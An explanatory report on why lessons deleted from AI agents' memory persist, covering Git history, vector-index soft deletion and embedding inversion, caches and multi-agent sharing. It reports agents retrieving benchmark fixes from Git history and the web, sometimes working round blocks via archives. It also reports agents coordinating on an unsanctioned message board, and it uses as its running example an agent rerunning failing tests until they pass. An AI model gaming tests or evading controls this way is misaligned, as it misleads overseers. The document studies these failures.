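Shekar, Abhishek H S and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, also committed an agent's reasoning. Their agent tries several approaches to a problem, and each step that receives a score becomes a commit containing the reasoning, the score and a record of the tools used. Abandoned attempts stay in the history, tagged as failures. Lessons for later problems go on a separate branch.

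Shekar and colleagues argue for Git because it lets a reviewer audit an agent's memory, and they don't claim that it makes agents more accurate. A reviewer can reconstruct what the agent had written at any step, compare a failed attempt with a successful one line by line, and check whether test answers had leaked into the agent's records. The researchers ran `git log -S` on their own experiment to check for leaked answers. They also compared Git with a plain text file, a graph, an embedding index and no memory. On 500 maths problems, a small model scored 65.8% with the Git memory and 66.6% with none, a difference well within chance. An earlier gain of 15 points on 40 science questions shrank to one point when they repeated the test with 98 questions.

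The agent retrieves its memories with the same kind of search. GitOfThoughts can search the messages and changes of past commits directly, whereas an agent in Letta's system normally reads the current files rather than the old versions the system keeps. If an operator removed a lesson from GitOfThoughts with a new commit, the agent's next query could still match the commit that introduced it. Shekar and colleagues didn't test deletion, but their design seems to require rewriting the history even to remove a lesson from ordinary retrieval.

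For the payment rule, the operator may well prefer to keep the record. If the fault charged customers twice, someone will want to know when the agent began to ignore the failures and which releases followed. A complete rewrite would destroy that evidence.

### Lessons that survive as code

Suppose the team does everything possible to remove the sentence from the repository. The retry script is still there:

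```
for attempt in 1 2 3 4 5; do
  run_payment_tests && exit 0
done
exit 1
```

A text search won't single out the script, because the words it shares with the deleted line, "payment" and "tests", also appear in much of the shop's legitimate code. A search by meaning might do better, but only if someone thought to search the code as well as the notes.

The same lesson can take other forms. A test setting might read `retries: 5`. A comment above a test might read "slow bank sandbox, give it a few goes", which excuses the failures without mentioning the rule. An instruction file might include an instruction for agents to check payments with the script. That instruction looks harmless, and a person may have written it long before anyone questioned the agent's notes.

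These copies can take effect without the agent inferring anything. An agent that follows the instruction file may see only the final pass and so have no reason to investigate. In this respect the script is worse than the original note, which at least recorded that the tests were failing.

An agent that reads the script can work out most of the lesson, because the loop makes little sense unless someone believed that a failure followed by a pass was acceptable. Git can show which commit last changed each line, and the message on the commit that added the loop may include the reason, for example "add retries for flaky payment tests". The agent could then write the rule into its notes again, or copy the loop when it adds tests for refunds.

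Teams often want memories to carry over into code this way. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a review agent that learns a project's format for log messages. Another agent checks that memory and applies the format to its own work. If someone later deleted the memory, the code would still contain many examples of the format, and a new agent would have good reason to treat them as the project's convention.

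It is less certain how far an agent would generalise from a single script. Shekar and colleagues gave models a worked maths problem that used the right method with different numbers. The example didn't help the 7-billion-parameter model or the 32-billion-parameter one. Both scored about four points lower than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the worked example was nearly identical to the new problem, the smaller model gained 12 to 13.5 points and the larger one gained 22.5 to 28.5.

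By that evidence, the script is more likely to preserve the lesson for the payment tests than to spread it to refunds or deliveries. The comparison is loose, though, because a retry loop is much simpler than a method in mathematics, the agent can run it without understanding it, and the models in the study were far weaker than the coding agents of late 2026.

The commit history is the operator's best way to find these copies. The commit that added the line in March also shows what else changed in the same step, possibly including the script, and nearby commits may show the test setting and the comment. It makes sense to check these commits before rewriting the history, because once they are gone, the operator would have to find the loop by reading the code.

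## What do databases, search indexes and caches keep?

Git keeps old versions of a file so that developers can go back to them. Databases and search indexes also keep deleted text, sometimes by design and sometimes because erasing it immediately would slow them down.

### History tables

mem0, the memory layer that turns conversations into stored facts, uses two databases by default. Qdrant, a search database, holds the memories themselves. The other one holds recent messages and a history of changes to each memory. It runs on SQLite, software that keeps a whole database in a single file. A history helps an operator find out how a memory came to be wrong, but *Forget the Lineage* reports that in version 2.2.1, deleting a memory writes its old text into the history.

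The researchers ran mem0 on six user messages containing three secrets: a door code, a manager's name and a confirmation number from a vet. mem0 wrote 11 memories. The researchers then searched for the topics the user wanted forgotten and deleted all three matches. After that, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk, in the history database and in Qdrant's own file. In a longer run, with 60 messages and a larger model, they deleted 20 memories, and six secrets remained in the history database. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the history table keeps deleted text by design, so chance had little effect on the result.

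Version 2.2.1 came out on 25 September 2026. Releasebot's *mem0 Release Notes* (2026), a collection of official release notes last updated that day, lists no newer Python release. The notes for 2.2.1 describe a change to how mem0 records new memories in the history but no change to what it does on deletion, so any fix would have to be more recent.

Mem0's documentation page *Delete Memory* presents deletion as a way to satisfy the right to erasure in both the hosted service and the open-source software. Elsewhere, Mem0 advises customers to create memories for a test user, delete them and check that a search finds none. The software in the case study would probably pass that test with every secret still on disk. Mem0 also warns there that conversation logs, uploaded files and backups need their own controls, but the history database is part of mem0 itself.

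Even commands meant to erase everything have left data behind. Mem0's change log, *SDK & Tools* (2026), lists a June fix for a reset command that cleared the history but not the saved messages. According to NewReleases' *Mem0 Python SDK (v2.0.13)*, a later release fixed a reset that could silently leave old embeddings on disk when the software could not delete their folder.

Deleting the latest version of a memory can also make an older version reappear in ordinary searches. Since April, Mem0 has added new memories without overwriting old ones, and it links each new version to those it replaces. Suppose the shop's agent had saved "rerun the payment tests until they pass" and later changed it to "rerun the payment tests up to five times". If an operator deletes only the newer rule, a search may return the original. In May, Mem0 added an option that deletes the older versions too, but it is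 off by default.

### Database pages marked free

SQLite divides its file into blocks called *pages*. When a program deletes a row, SQLite normally marks the space as free and leaves the old bytes there until new data overwrites them. Queries no longer return the row, but a search of the raw file can still find it. In a larger experiment in *Forget the Lineage*, all 35 deleted messages were still in free pages. Qdrant's file is also a SQLite database, so the secrets in it may have survived the same way.

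How long deleted text lasts depends on how soon the database reuses the space. A busy database may overwrite it within minutes, while one that stores an agent's rarely changed memory could keep it for months. Every backup of the file also copies the free pages, including any deleted text still in them.

Some systems don't remove a deleted record from the database immediately. An old version of the memory system Zep, which is no longer supported, marked a record as deleted by adding a date, and a clean-up process removed marked records every 60 minutes by default. This limits how long the complete record stays in the database, but its bytes may remain on disk after the clean-up.

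### How a search index deletes an embedding

The shop also has a document search index, which holds the old rule and its embedding. The operator's edit to the notes file doesn't automatically update the index. Until some process does, the agent can search for "payment tests failing" and get the deleted line back word for word.

Once the index processes the deletion, searches skip the entry, but its data often stays on disk because of how these indexes are built. Comparing a query with every stored embedding takes too long in a large collection, so many vector databases link the embeddings in a graph. The usual design is *HNSW* (hierarchical navigable small world). Each embedding is a node with links to some of its nearest neighbours. The bottom layer of the graph contains every node, and each layer above contains fewer. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest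 to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current node, the search drops to the next layer and continues, so it checks only a small part of the collection.

Removing a node would also remove the paths that run through it, and the software would have to repair the graph. Soft deletion avoids that work by marking the entry as deleted and leaving the node in place. Searches can still pass through the node but don't return it.

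*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examines what three systems that store embeddings keep after a deletion. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts in ChromaDB and deleted 500 through its normal interface. The interface no longer returned those records, but the folder stayed the same size, and the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings almost unchanged by reading the index file directly. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function, so an application can only hide entries, and every embedding was still there. The team's tool couldn't read Weaviate's storage format. Weaviate's folder grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained but doesn't prove it.

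### Turning an embedding back into text

An intruder who has copied an embedding still has to turn a list of numbers into words. Chakraborttii and colleagues used Vec2Text, a model that guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses the difference from the stolen embedding to improve the guess. The researchers allowed 20 rounds, but a single round gave 98.4% of the best quality and took about 31 milliseconds. At that speed, one graphics card could process a million embeddings in under nine hours.

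The recovered text is rarely a close copy. The team scored it with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original wording reappears in the same order. The Wikipedia excerpts scored 0.207 on average. Part of that is chance, because the score was still 0.073 when the researchers buried the embeddings in so much noise that almost nothing of them remained. Names and other details can survive even when the wording doesn't, and how many do depends on the data:

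| Deleted data | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 46.4% of locations, 44.7% of affiliations, 25.5% of names, 6.2% of organisations |
| 1,000 invented clinical records | Gender in 73.4%, first name in 65.0%, surname in 49.9%, diagnosis in 28.0%, drug in 3.4%; no birth dates or record numbers |
| 1,000 simulated patient histories | Age and gender in 100% |
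| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing (ROUGE-L below 0.01) |
| Photographs of 158 people | The right person in 99% |
| 50 microscope images of tissue | The right tissue class in 100% |

The surnames are the strongest of the text results. The team gave Vec2Text 200 lists of random numbers to test whether it was just generating plausible patients. About 42% of the outputs contained a person's name, but none matched a surname in the data. The gender figures are weaker evidence because a guess would be right about half the time.

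The invented records follow a template, which probably makes them easier to recover than a doctor's notes. On the real notes, recovery rose to 0.232 only after the team retrained the model on medical text that included notes from the same collection. That score covers only the records the team kept for the evaluation. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that storage leaves both kinds of record equally exposed, because an intruder can keep the embeddings until a better model exists.

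The image results come from a different test, in which the researchers gave each deleted embedding the label of its closest matches among the images still in the database. They didn't reconstruct any pictures. To identify someone this way, an intruder would need other labelled photographs of the same person. The tissue test had only two possible labels.

The paper also claims that an attacker needn't know which model produced the embeddings. Its evidence is weak, because the team used other embedding models only to compare finished reconstructions with the originals. When the embeddings came from an OpenAI model, ROUGE-L dropped to 0.020. An attacker probably needs an inversion model that suits the embeddings, though the makers of popular open models have made that fairly easy.

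None of these collections contains agent lessons. The payment rule is one short sentence, so it may be easier to recover than a long Wikipedia excerpt. An intruder might not need to invert anything, because the plain text may also be in the database's free pages, as the mem0 files suggest.

As a defence, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt the embeddings and destroy the key when a user asks for deletion. Encrypting 500 embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and the attack then recovered nothing. They report that rebuilding the index gave no protection, but in that comparison the intruder had copied the file before the rebuild. They acknowledge that a copy made before encryption would be just as readable. If the key is stored in an ordinary SQLite database, it can remain in the database's free pages after the operator deletes it.

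Mem0 also describes recoverable embeddings as a problem with ordinary vector databases. It addresses this by tying each memory to a user, so that a deletion request covers the right entries. This helps select what to delete, but it doesn't change what the index leaves on disk.

### What a search returns after a deletion

A soft-deleted node keeps its links, so it could in principle still affect which other entries a search finds. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in applications that give search results to a language model. They first checked that deletion worked. In 270 trials across five databases, a deleted record never reappeared in the first 40 results.

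In the main experiment, the researchers stored 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB. They wrote a query that returned a chosen record first, deleted that record and compared the top five results before and after. They did this for 18 records, each with three versions of the index. The average embedding of the top five moved by a median of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they instead deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the chosen record caused the larger shift in 53 of 54 comparisons, and it also changed the wording of the results more.

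Deleting the top search result moves the sixth into the top five, and this alone changes the average. Deleting a record from outside the top five has no such effect. This is a simpler explanation for the shift than the one Mukkuzhi and colleagues give, which is that the deleted record still shapes the search through the links it left in the graph. They also rebuilt the whole index without the deleted record, and the shift was still exactly 0.1522. A newly built graph has none of the old links, so those links can hardly be the cause.

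The researchers instead take the rebuild as a sign that even a new index can't restore the layout that would have existed if the record had never been stored. But behavioural forgetting should be judged against an agent that never stored the record, and that agent would presumably also see the sixth result in fifth place. The simpler explanation doesn't account for one finding, which is that a prototype that restored the neighbours' earlier links reduced the shift to 0.0012. It is hard to see how repairing links could do that while the top result was still missing, unless the team measured the shift from a different starting point.

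The paper presents the shift as a privacy risk because someone who can query the system before and after a deletion might detect it. With five queries, detection succeeded 61.1% of the time. This is a much smaller leak than a readable embedding, because the attacker must already suspect that a particular record was deleted and can't recover its contents this way.

The entries that move up to fill the gap may matter more to an agent. In an exploratory test, Mukkuzhi and colleagues gave the changed results to a small Llama model and report that it wrote incorrect instructions for patients, using text from neighbouring records. In the online shop, the entries closest to the deleted rule are likely to be other versions of it, so deleting one copy can make another more visible. A search that used to return the agent's own note might now return the weekly summary or the colleague's page on testing,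 which had ranked too low to appear before.

### Caches

Services that run language models also use caches to avoid processing the same text twice. The KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results, matters most while a session is still running. If the lesson was in the context window, the results for all the text after it depend on it. Deleting the entry from the memory store changes neither the text in the window nor these results.

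Yao and colleagues found that deleting the memory record made no difference, and agents still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of episodes. Telling the agents to forget it seemed to work when the researchers asked a single question, but asking six differently worded questions got the information out every time. The live session also contains summaries and plans based on the information, so these figures don't show the effect of the cache alone. To clean such a session, the researchers cut the cache back to the point before the information arrived and replay what followed.

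The KV cache is much less of a problem in a new session, because a service can reuse cached results only for the opening text that two prompts share exactly. Once the rule is missing from the notes, the new prompt differs from the old one at that point, and the model has to compute the rest again. The old results for the rule and the text after it may stay in the server's memory for a while, but the service can't reuse them for a prompt without the rule.

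An application may also cache a finished answer or a tool result and return it when the same request comes in again. If the cached text contains the rule, even a new session can retrieve the rule until the entry expires.

mem0's store of recent messages can have a similar effect. mem0 saves the last ten messages of each session and shows them to the model that writes new memories. If an operator deletes a memory while the message behind it is still among those ten, the model could extract the same memory again.

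### Which copies can the agent reach?

Whether a leftover copy matters for the agent's behaviour depends on whether its ordinary tools can return it:

| Copy | How the agent could get it | Who else could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a search index that nobody has updated | An ordinary search | Anyone who can use the search |
| Older version of a mem0 memory | A memory search | Anyone who can search the memories |
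| Cached answer or tool result | The same request again | Users who share the cache |
| Context and KV cache of a running session | Already available to the model | Someone with access to the server's memory |
| mem0's history table | Not through a memory search | Anyone who can open the file |
| Free database pages | Not through a query | Someone who can search the raw file |
| Soft-deleted embedding | Not through a search | Someone with the index file and an inversion model |

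The copies in the last three rows make up most of what stays in storage, and an agent that only searches its memory won't find them. A database administrator, a thief with a stolen backup, or anyone who finds a badly secured storage folder might. If the copy contains a door code or a diagnosis, that exposure is a serious failure, however well the agent behaves. It hardly matters for the payment rule, since an intruder gains little from learning that someone once reran some tests. An operator who wants the agent to stop rerunning them should update the search index and start a new session before dealing with free pages.

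This division assumes that the agent can't open the database files, but some agents can. A coding agent with a command line, running on the same machine and under the same user account as mem0, could read the history table with one command, since its text isn't encrypted. A plain text search of the database file might also find a deleted sentence in its free pages. Recovering a soft-deleted embedding would take more effort, because the agent would have to extract it from the index and run an inversion model, so it's unlikely to do this by accident.

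## How can shared notes and other agents' memories bring a lesson back?

An operator can delete a lesson from every file and database that belongs to an agent, and the agent can still get it back from another agent. In the online shop example, the team's notes and a second agent's memory both contain the rule about rerunning payment tests, and neither copy changes when the operator edits the first agent's memory.

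### How agents share what they have learned

Early multi-agent systems gave each agent its own memory and let the agents exchange messages, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). Later systems added places that every agent could read, such as a common search index or a shared document, partly to avoid duplicated work. The effect of a deletion depends on which of these a team uses:

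| Form of sharing | Effect of deleting the lesson from one agent's memory | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| One common store | Every agent loses the entry | Notes that an agent wrote while the entry was there |
| A team notes file | None on the file | The agent's next look at the file |
| Messages between agents | None on messages already sent | A recipient that repeats the advice |
| Copied skill files | None on the other copies | An agent that loads or passes on an old copy |
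| Separate stores that read from one another | The other stores keep the lesson | The next synchronisation or search |

A shared store is the easiest to clean, because one deletion removes the entry for every agent. But agents that have already loaded the entry keep it in context until their session ends, and anything they wrote based on it remains.

A lesson is harder to remove from *skill files*, which contain instructions for one kind of task and sometimes scripts. Suppose the agent had put its rule into a skill for releasing new versions of the shop, and three colleagues had copied that skill into their own agents' folders. The operator would have to find all three copies, which the colleagues may have renamed or edited.

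When agents keep separate stores, the software that synchronises them can undo the deletion. If it finds the rule in one store but not the other and has no record of deletions, it can't distinguish a rule the first agent deleted from one it never received. It may then copy the rule back, much as a colleague's old clone can restore a deleted line to a repository. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes treating agents' memories as replicas of one another. The agents' records can differ, but their beliefs and safety limits have to be compatible. When a premise turns out to be wrong, a coordinated rollback removes it from the active memory of the agents taking part, but it can't reach other agents.

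### How fast and how far a lesson spreads

In a shared store, other agents can find a new lesson almost at once. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this on MemClaw, a memory service they built. One agent saved 40 facts for its own group of agents. Three other agents in the group then searched for each fact and found it in 117 of 120 cases, while two agents from outside the group found nothing in 80 searches. In a separate timing test with eight facts, the reading agent found each fact on its first search, after a median of 0.83 seconds.

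In another of their experiments, agents searched for secrets that belonged to one agent or one group, and 72 of the 164 searches that should have found nothing returned the secret. These searches used a key for the whole organisation and relied on a filter to restrict the results. It is unclear why this experiment had so many leaks when the other had none. An operator cleaning up after a bad lesson shouldn't assume that only its intended group has read it.

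Saving a correction to the shared store can also fail. MemClaw refuses new entries that closely resemble existing ones, so it may reject "the payment tests do not fail at random" because the store already contains "the payment tests fail at random". When Margalit and colleagues saved pairs of contradictory facts, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 entries as near-duplicates, partly because the test sentences were repetitive. In all 90 cases where both facts were saved, it correctly marked the older one as outdated. The operator in the example would therefore have to check that the correction had been saved.

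These experiments show that other agents can find a lesson, but not that they act on it. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether a preference for long answers could affect a later agent's behaviour through stored memories. A first agent wrote four answers to each question, and a judge that favoured length chose one for the memory store. A later agent answered new questions with the stored answers as examples. Liu compared its behaviour with that of an agent using an unbiased store, on a distance scale where zero means no difference. The distance was 13.18 for DeepSeek V4-Chat and zero for the stronger DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was also zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single exploratory run.

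The abstract also gives a value of 11.45 for a second bias, a preference for phrases such as "studies show". That number came from one run that Liu couldn't repeat, and all 15 controlled runs gave zero. The length difference was small, with biased answers averaging 298 words and unbiased ones 290. But when only a fifth of the stored answers were biased, the distance was still 1.2, compared with 9.7 when all of them were. An operator who removed most of the bad examples might therefore reduce the effect without ending it, at least with a susceptible model.

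Influence can also spread through text that looks harmless. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared 200 pairs of multi-agent runs and found that summaries of hostile conversations could pass a toxicity check and still push later agents towards toxic replies. It helped to clean the conversation before the model summarised it. In a shared store, checking only the finished summary can therefore miss this influence.

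### When another agent's journal revives a rule

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) is the closest test of whether a lesson can come back. It used rules that an organisation had withdrawn and replaced. In one scenario, an old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule forbade this. The memory system, Graphiti, marked the old rule as invalid but kept it, and a normal search still returned it. Agents then took the unsafe action in 44.2% of trials, compared with none when a filter hid invalid records.

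But agents often write down their decisions. In the next experiment, a first agent saw the old rule and took the unsafe action in 714 of 1,620 runs, and the researchers saved its decision to the store. New agents then received related tasks in three rounds, with the filter on. The table gives the percentage that took the unsafe action.

| How the first agent's decision entered the store | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
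|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers saved it as an explicit record | 71.6 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Graphiti's usual process decided what to keep | 7.5 | 7.8 | 12.8 |

The filter removed the old rule but let the first agent's decision through because nothing marked it as invalid. The figure in the second row is much lower because Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. Of the 22 that stayed current, 19 led to the unsafe action in the first round. The first row is closer to what a team would see if its agents deliberately log their decisions.

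The shop could have the same problem. Before May, the first agent might have written in a shared release log, "payment tests passed on the third run, released". Even after the operator deletes the rule, a second agent could read that entry in June and treat it as a precedent.

A review by another agent may not catch this. Shen and colleagues also had three agents share a store in which the old rule was still visible. An *executor* did the task and logged its decision, a *reviewer* answered a separately worded question about what the policy required, and a *planner* decided what applied to the next request. When the executor chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs. Without the executor's log, the figure was 81.7%, so the log raised already high agreement by about 15 percentage points. With the filter on for all three agents, none took the unsafe action in 810 runs.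 Shen and colleagues point out that the filter protects only the agents that use it, so filtering the executor's searches but not the reviewer's leaves the reviewer exposed.

In Liu's results, newer models didn't pick up a habit from stored examples, but all nine models in Shen and colleagues' main experiment, including GPT-5.5, sometimes followed a withdrawn rule. A likely reason is that a rule is an instruction, whereas a long answer is only an example of style. The payment lesson is a rule, so it probably spreads more like the withdrawn policies. A standing instruction against it could help. In Shen and colleagues' main experiment, agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their prompt contained no safety rule, and in 12.9% when the prompt forbade the action. But the two groups of trials used different scenarios, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

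None of these studies erased a lesson from one agent's store and then measured how often another agent's copy restored it. Shen and colleagues hid the old record instead of erasing it, and the studies of spread deleted nothing. Saleh and colleagues deleted records, but they tested one agent's memory at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory and recommends testing it separately from task success, because an agent can complete a task while a deleted fact still shapes its answer.

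### How likely is a return?

Without such measurements, a calculation with invented numbers can at least show how the risk grows. Suppose the operator has cleaned one agent, but another agent still has the rule. In each session, the cleaned agent reads that copy with probability q, and reading it is enough to restore the lesson. If sessions are independent, the chance that the lesson stays away for k sessions is (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that it returns is

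1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>.

With q = 5% and k = 20, this is about 64%. If n other agents each have a copy, and the cleaned agent reads each copy independently with the same probability, the exponent becomes nk:

| Other agents with a copy | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 20 sessions | 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 2 | 40% | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| 5 | 72% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

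A small risk in each session adds up quickly for an agent that works every day. To keep the chance of a return below 10% over 20 sessions with one other agent, q would have to be about 0.5%, or one session in 190. If the agent adopts the rule only half the times it reads it, the effective q halves to 2.5%, and the chance of a return within 20 sessions falls from 64% to about 40%.

The independence assumption could easily be wrong, which would make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose half of all cleaned agents work on payments and see the copy in 10% of sessions, while the other half never see it. The average is still 5%, but only about 44% of agents regain the lesson within 20 sessions. An agent that reads the team's notes in every twentieth session also averages 5%, but it is certain to see the rule within 20 sessions.

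If five agents all saved the rule from the same page, their entries may also be so alike that one search returns all of them or none. The five copies then act like one, so the 20-session figure is closer to 64% than 99%. But an agent that regains the rule can pass it on to others, so the number of copies may grow while the operator is still cleaning up.

Shen and colleagues' three agents usually took the unsafe action in the same runs. Each agent took it in about 44% of runs, and all three did in 41.6%. If their choices had been independent, all three would have done so in about 8.5%. The agents shared a store and a scenario, and judging by the number of runs, they apparently all used the same model. A team that runs several copies of one model on the same notes should expect similar clustering.

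### Shared places that nobody curates

The operator can ask the owner of the team's notes to correct them, but other shared places have no real owner. Agents may leave drafts in a temporary folder, comments on old support tickets, or reports in a channel that people rarely read. Nobody thinks of these as memory or includes them in a clean-up, so their contents can remain available as long as the folder, ticket or channel exists.

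Agents can also use ordinary files as memory when they have no dedicated memory tool. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions. The agents could record those goals for a later agent, which might run on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. This is more deliberate than leaving a note about flaky tests, but an agent could pass on the payment rule through the same files.

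Agents can set up a shared place without the operator's knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, when they should have been working in isolation. An operator has to find such a place before cleaning it, which may require searching the agents' network traffic and file activity.

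Public web pages are the hardest to clean. Suppose the shop's agent had posted a public bug report for an open-source payment library and added that the tests pass after a few reruns. The team could delete its own post, but not the replies that quote it or the copies in search engines and web archives. Any agent with web search might find the advice there, including the shop's own agent the next time a payment test fails.

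## Do agents go looking for what has been deleted?

A surviving copy can get into an agent's context window in three ways:

- *Automatic loading*: the software puts the copy in the window, and the agent doesn't have to do anything.
- *Signposted search*: the software tells the agent where old records are, and the agent decides whether to read them.
- *Unprompted search*: the agent looks through files, history or the web without being pointed to them.

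Vendors' documentation describes agents loading memories automatically or searching where they have been told to look. Most of the evidence on unprompted search comes from coding benchmarks, where some agents often looked up existing answers. None of those tests involved a lesson that an operator had deleted.

### Copies that load automatically

Claude Code loads the agent's notes, the project's instruction file and the descriptions of the agent's skills before the user types anything, according to Anthropic's *Context window*. If the shop's agent had described its release skill as "release the shop, rerunning payment tests until they pass", every session would start with that rule in the agent's context, even if the agent never opened the skill.

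Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can write memories from its past conversations, called threads, though the feature is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, a background process waits until a thread has been idle for a while, then saves useful context from it to files in a local folder. The process redacts secrets, but this doesn't cover ordinary content such as advice about tests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, lists the folder's contents as a summary that goes into the agent's standing instructions, a longer file the agent can search, and separate recaps of individual threads.

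OpenAI advises users not to rely on editing these files by hand as their main control. An operator who deleted the payment rule from the summary might leave it in the recap of the March thread, and a later update could copy it back into the summary. Users can stop a thread from contributing to future memories, but the operator would have to know which threads contain the rule.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a more thorough clean-up of memory, offered as a research preview. A background job called a dream reads a memory store and up to 100 past transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. If the operator deletes the payment rule in May and then runs a dream that includes the April transcripts, the dream might record as an insight that failed payment tests kept passing when rerun. This would restore the deleted lesson even though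 no agent had searched for it.

The operator can leave out the transcripts that contain the rule, or tell the job which subjects to drop. Instructions about a particular sentence generally have no effect, and Anthropic recommends making such edits in the new store afterwards. A dream also adds copies, because it leaves the old store unchanged and its own transcript remains available.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's newer memory can also update itself from past chats, although it is off by default in the versions for healthcare and regulated workplaces.

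### Software that points to old transcripts

Compaction loses details, so some products tell the agent where to find the full conversation. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the agent a summary and a reference to the chat-history file. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that the agent can search this file for details missing from the summary. Cursor also saves long tool results and terminal output as files. The agent could therefore still find the test output behind the payment rule, even if neither the summary nor the notes mention it.

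*Claude Code System Prompts*, a published collection of the instructions that Claude Code gives its models, includes a prompt for a subagent that searches the transcript files of past sessions and returns the sessions that match.

Other designs leave the decision to the user. When Claude's chat product gained a memory in 2025, each conversation started with nothing from the user's past chats loaded, and the model had two tools for searching them. According to Willison's *Claude Memory*, this memory became active only when the user explicitly called on it.

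Users can add their own signposts. *csift 0.10.4*, a free program for searching Claude Code transcripts, comes with instructions that tell the agent when to use it. The program can also rebuild a file from the reads and edits recorded in a transcript. If a suitable transcript survives, the shop's agent might be able to use csift to restore its notes as they stood in April, including the line the operator has since deleted. Users can also set csift to put the recent conversation back into the context window after each compaction, so that a signposted copy becomes one that loads automatically.

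All of these documents describe what an agent can do. None of them reports how often agents actually open an old transcript.

### Coding agents that look up existing fixes

Companies have measured unprompted search mostly as a side effect of testing coding skill. In SWE-bench and related benchmarks, an agent receives a real software project as it stood before its developers fixed a known bug. The agent has to fix the bug, and automated tests check the fix. The developers' fix is already public, and in many of the test environments it was also in the project's Git history, because the benchmark had rolled back the files but kept the later commits.

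Warnings about this go back to at least 2025. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* cites a Meta report from that year on leaked benchmark answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) cites another 2025 report about SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark related to SWE-bench. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits from the environments they distribute.

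For Cursor's 2026 audit, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditor had no information about which runs had passed. It found that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Claude found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the Git history in 9%.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Bugs whose fixes the agent had retrieved accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but it lost only 14 points when it couldn't look fixes up, so it could probably have fixed roughly three-quarters of those bugs by itself. An agent may search even when it doesn't need to, perhaps because searching is quicker.

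Cursor sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people compare such products, but its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0% in the audit. Closing the same routes lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, and Jain concludes that newer models look up answers far more often. But a change in score measures how much an agent gained from looking up answers, and an agent can do so often and gain very little.

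Shi (2026) said in the conference talk *DeepSWE* that Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, found that Opus 4.6 tried to recover the fix from the Git history 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. The figure was about 1% for Gemini models, and Datacurve saw no cases among GPT models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* instead describes the 25% and 18% as the share of each Claude model's *passing* runs that relied on a retrieved fix, and puts the share of all reviewed runs at a little over 12% for both models. VentureBeat's version is probably right, since it is more precise about what Datacurve counted. Datacurve reviewed only about 90 runs per model and used a language model as the judge, and VentureBeat cautions that the results need independent reproduction.

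Superconductor, which sells custom benchmarks, tested agents on ten tasks from its own codebase. Rajendhran reports the results of 339 runs in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*. Every agent used Git, but they retrieved the finished solution in only 49 runs (14%). In 32 of these they reused it directly, and in 17 they relied on it while writing their own version. xAI's Grok 4.5 retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 runs. Claude Fable 5 accounted for one of the 49 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for 16, so Datacurve's clean result for earlier GPT models doesn't hold for their successors.

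Agents also differ in how long they keep looking. After Superconductor cut off the later history and blocked GitHub, only two agents tried to fetch more history. A model in training at Poolside, a company that trains coding models, was more persistent. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%, because it had started finding fixes in the Git history. Staff removed that history, but further review found agents looking for the same projects on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives, package registries and another code-hosting site.

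In one of these runs, an agent tried to download an old release of a software library to see how a function looked before recent changes, but the attempt ended in an error. This is close to searching for deleted text. Adams and colleagues also point to a run on a different benchmark in which GPT-5.4 searched the web for a reference solution. Datacurve's figure of zero for GPT models therefore covers only one kind of search.

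All four companies sell coding products or data, and results like these help them argue that public benchmarks mislead buyers. But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, also treats the Git history as an exploit to close.

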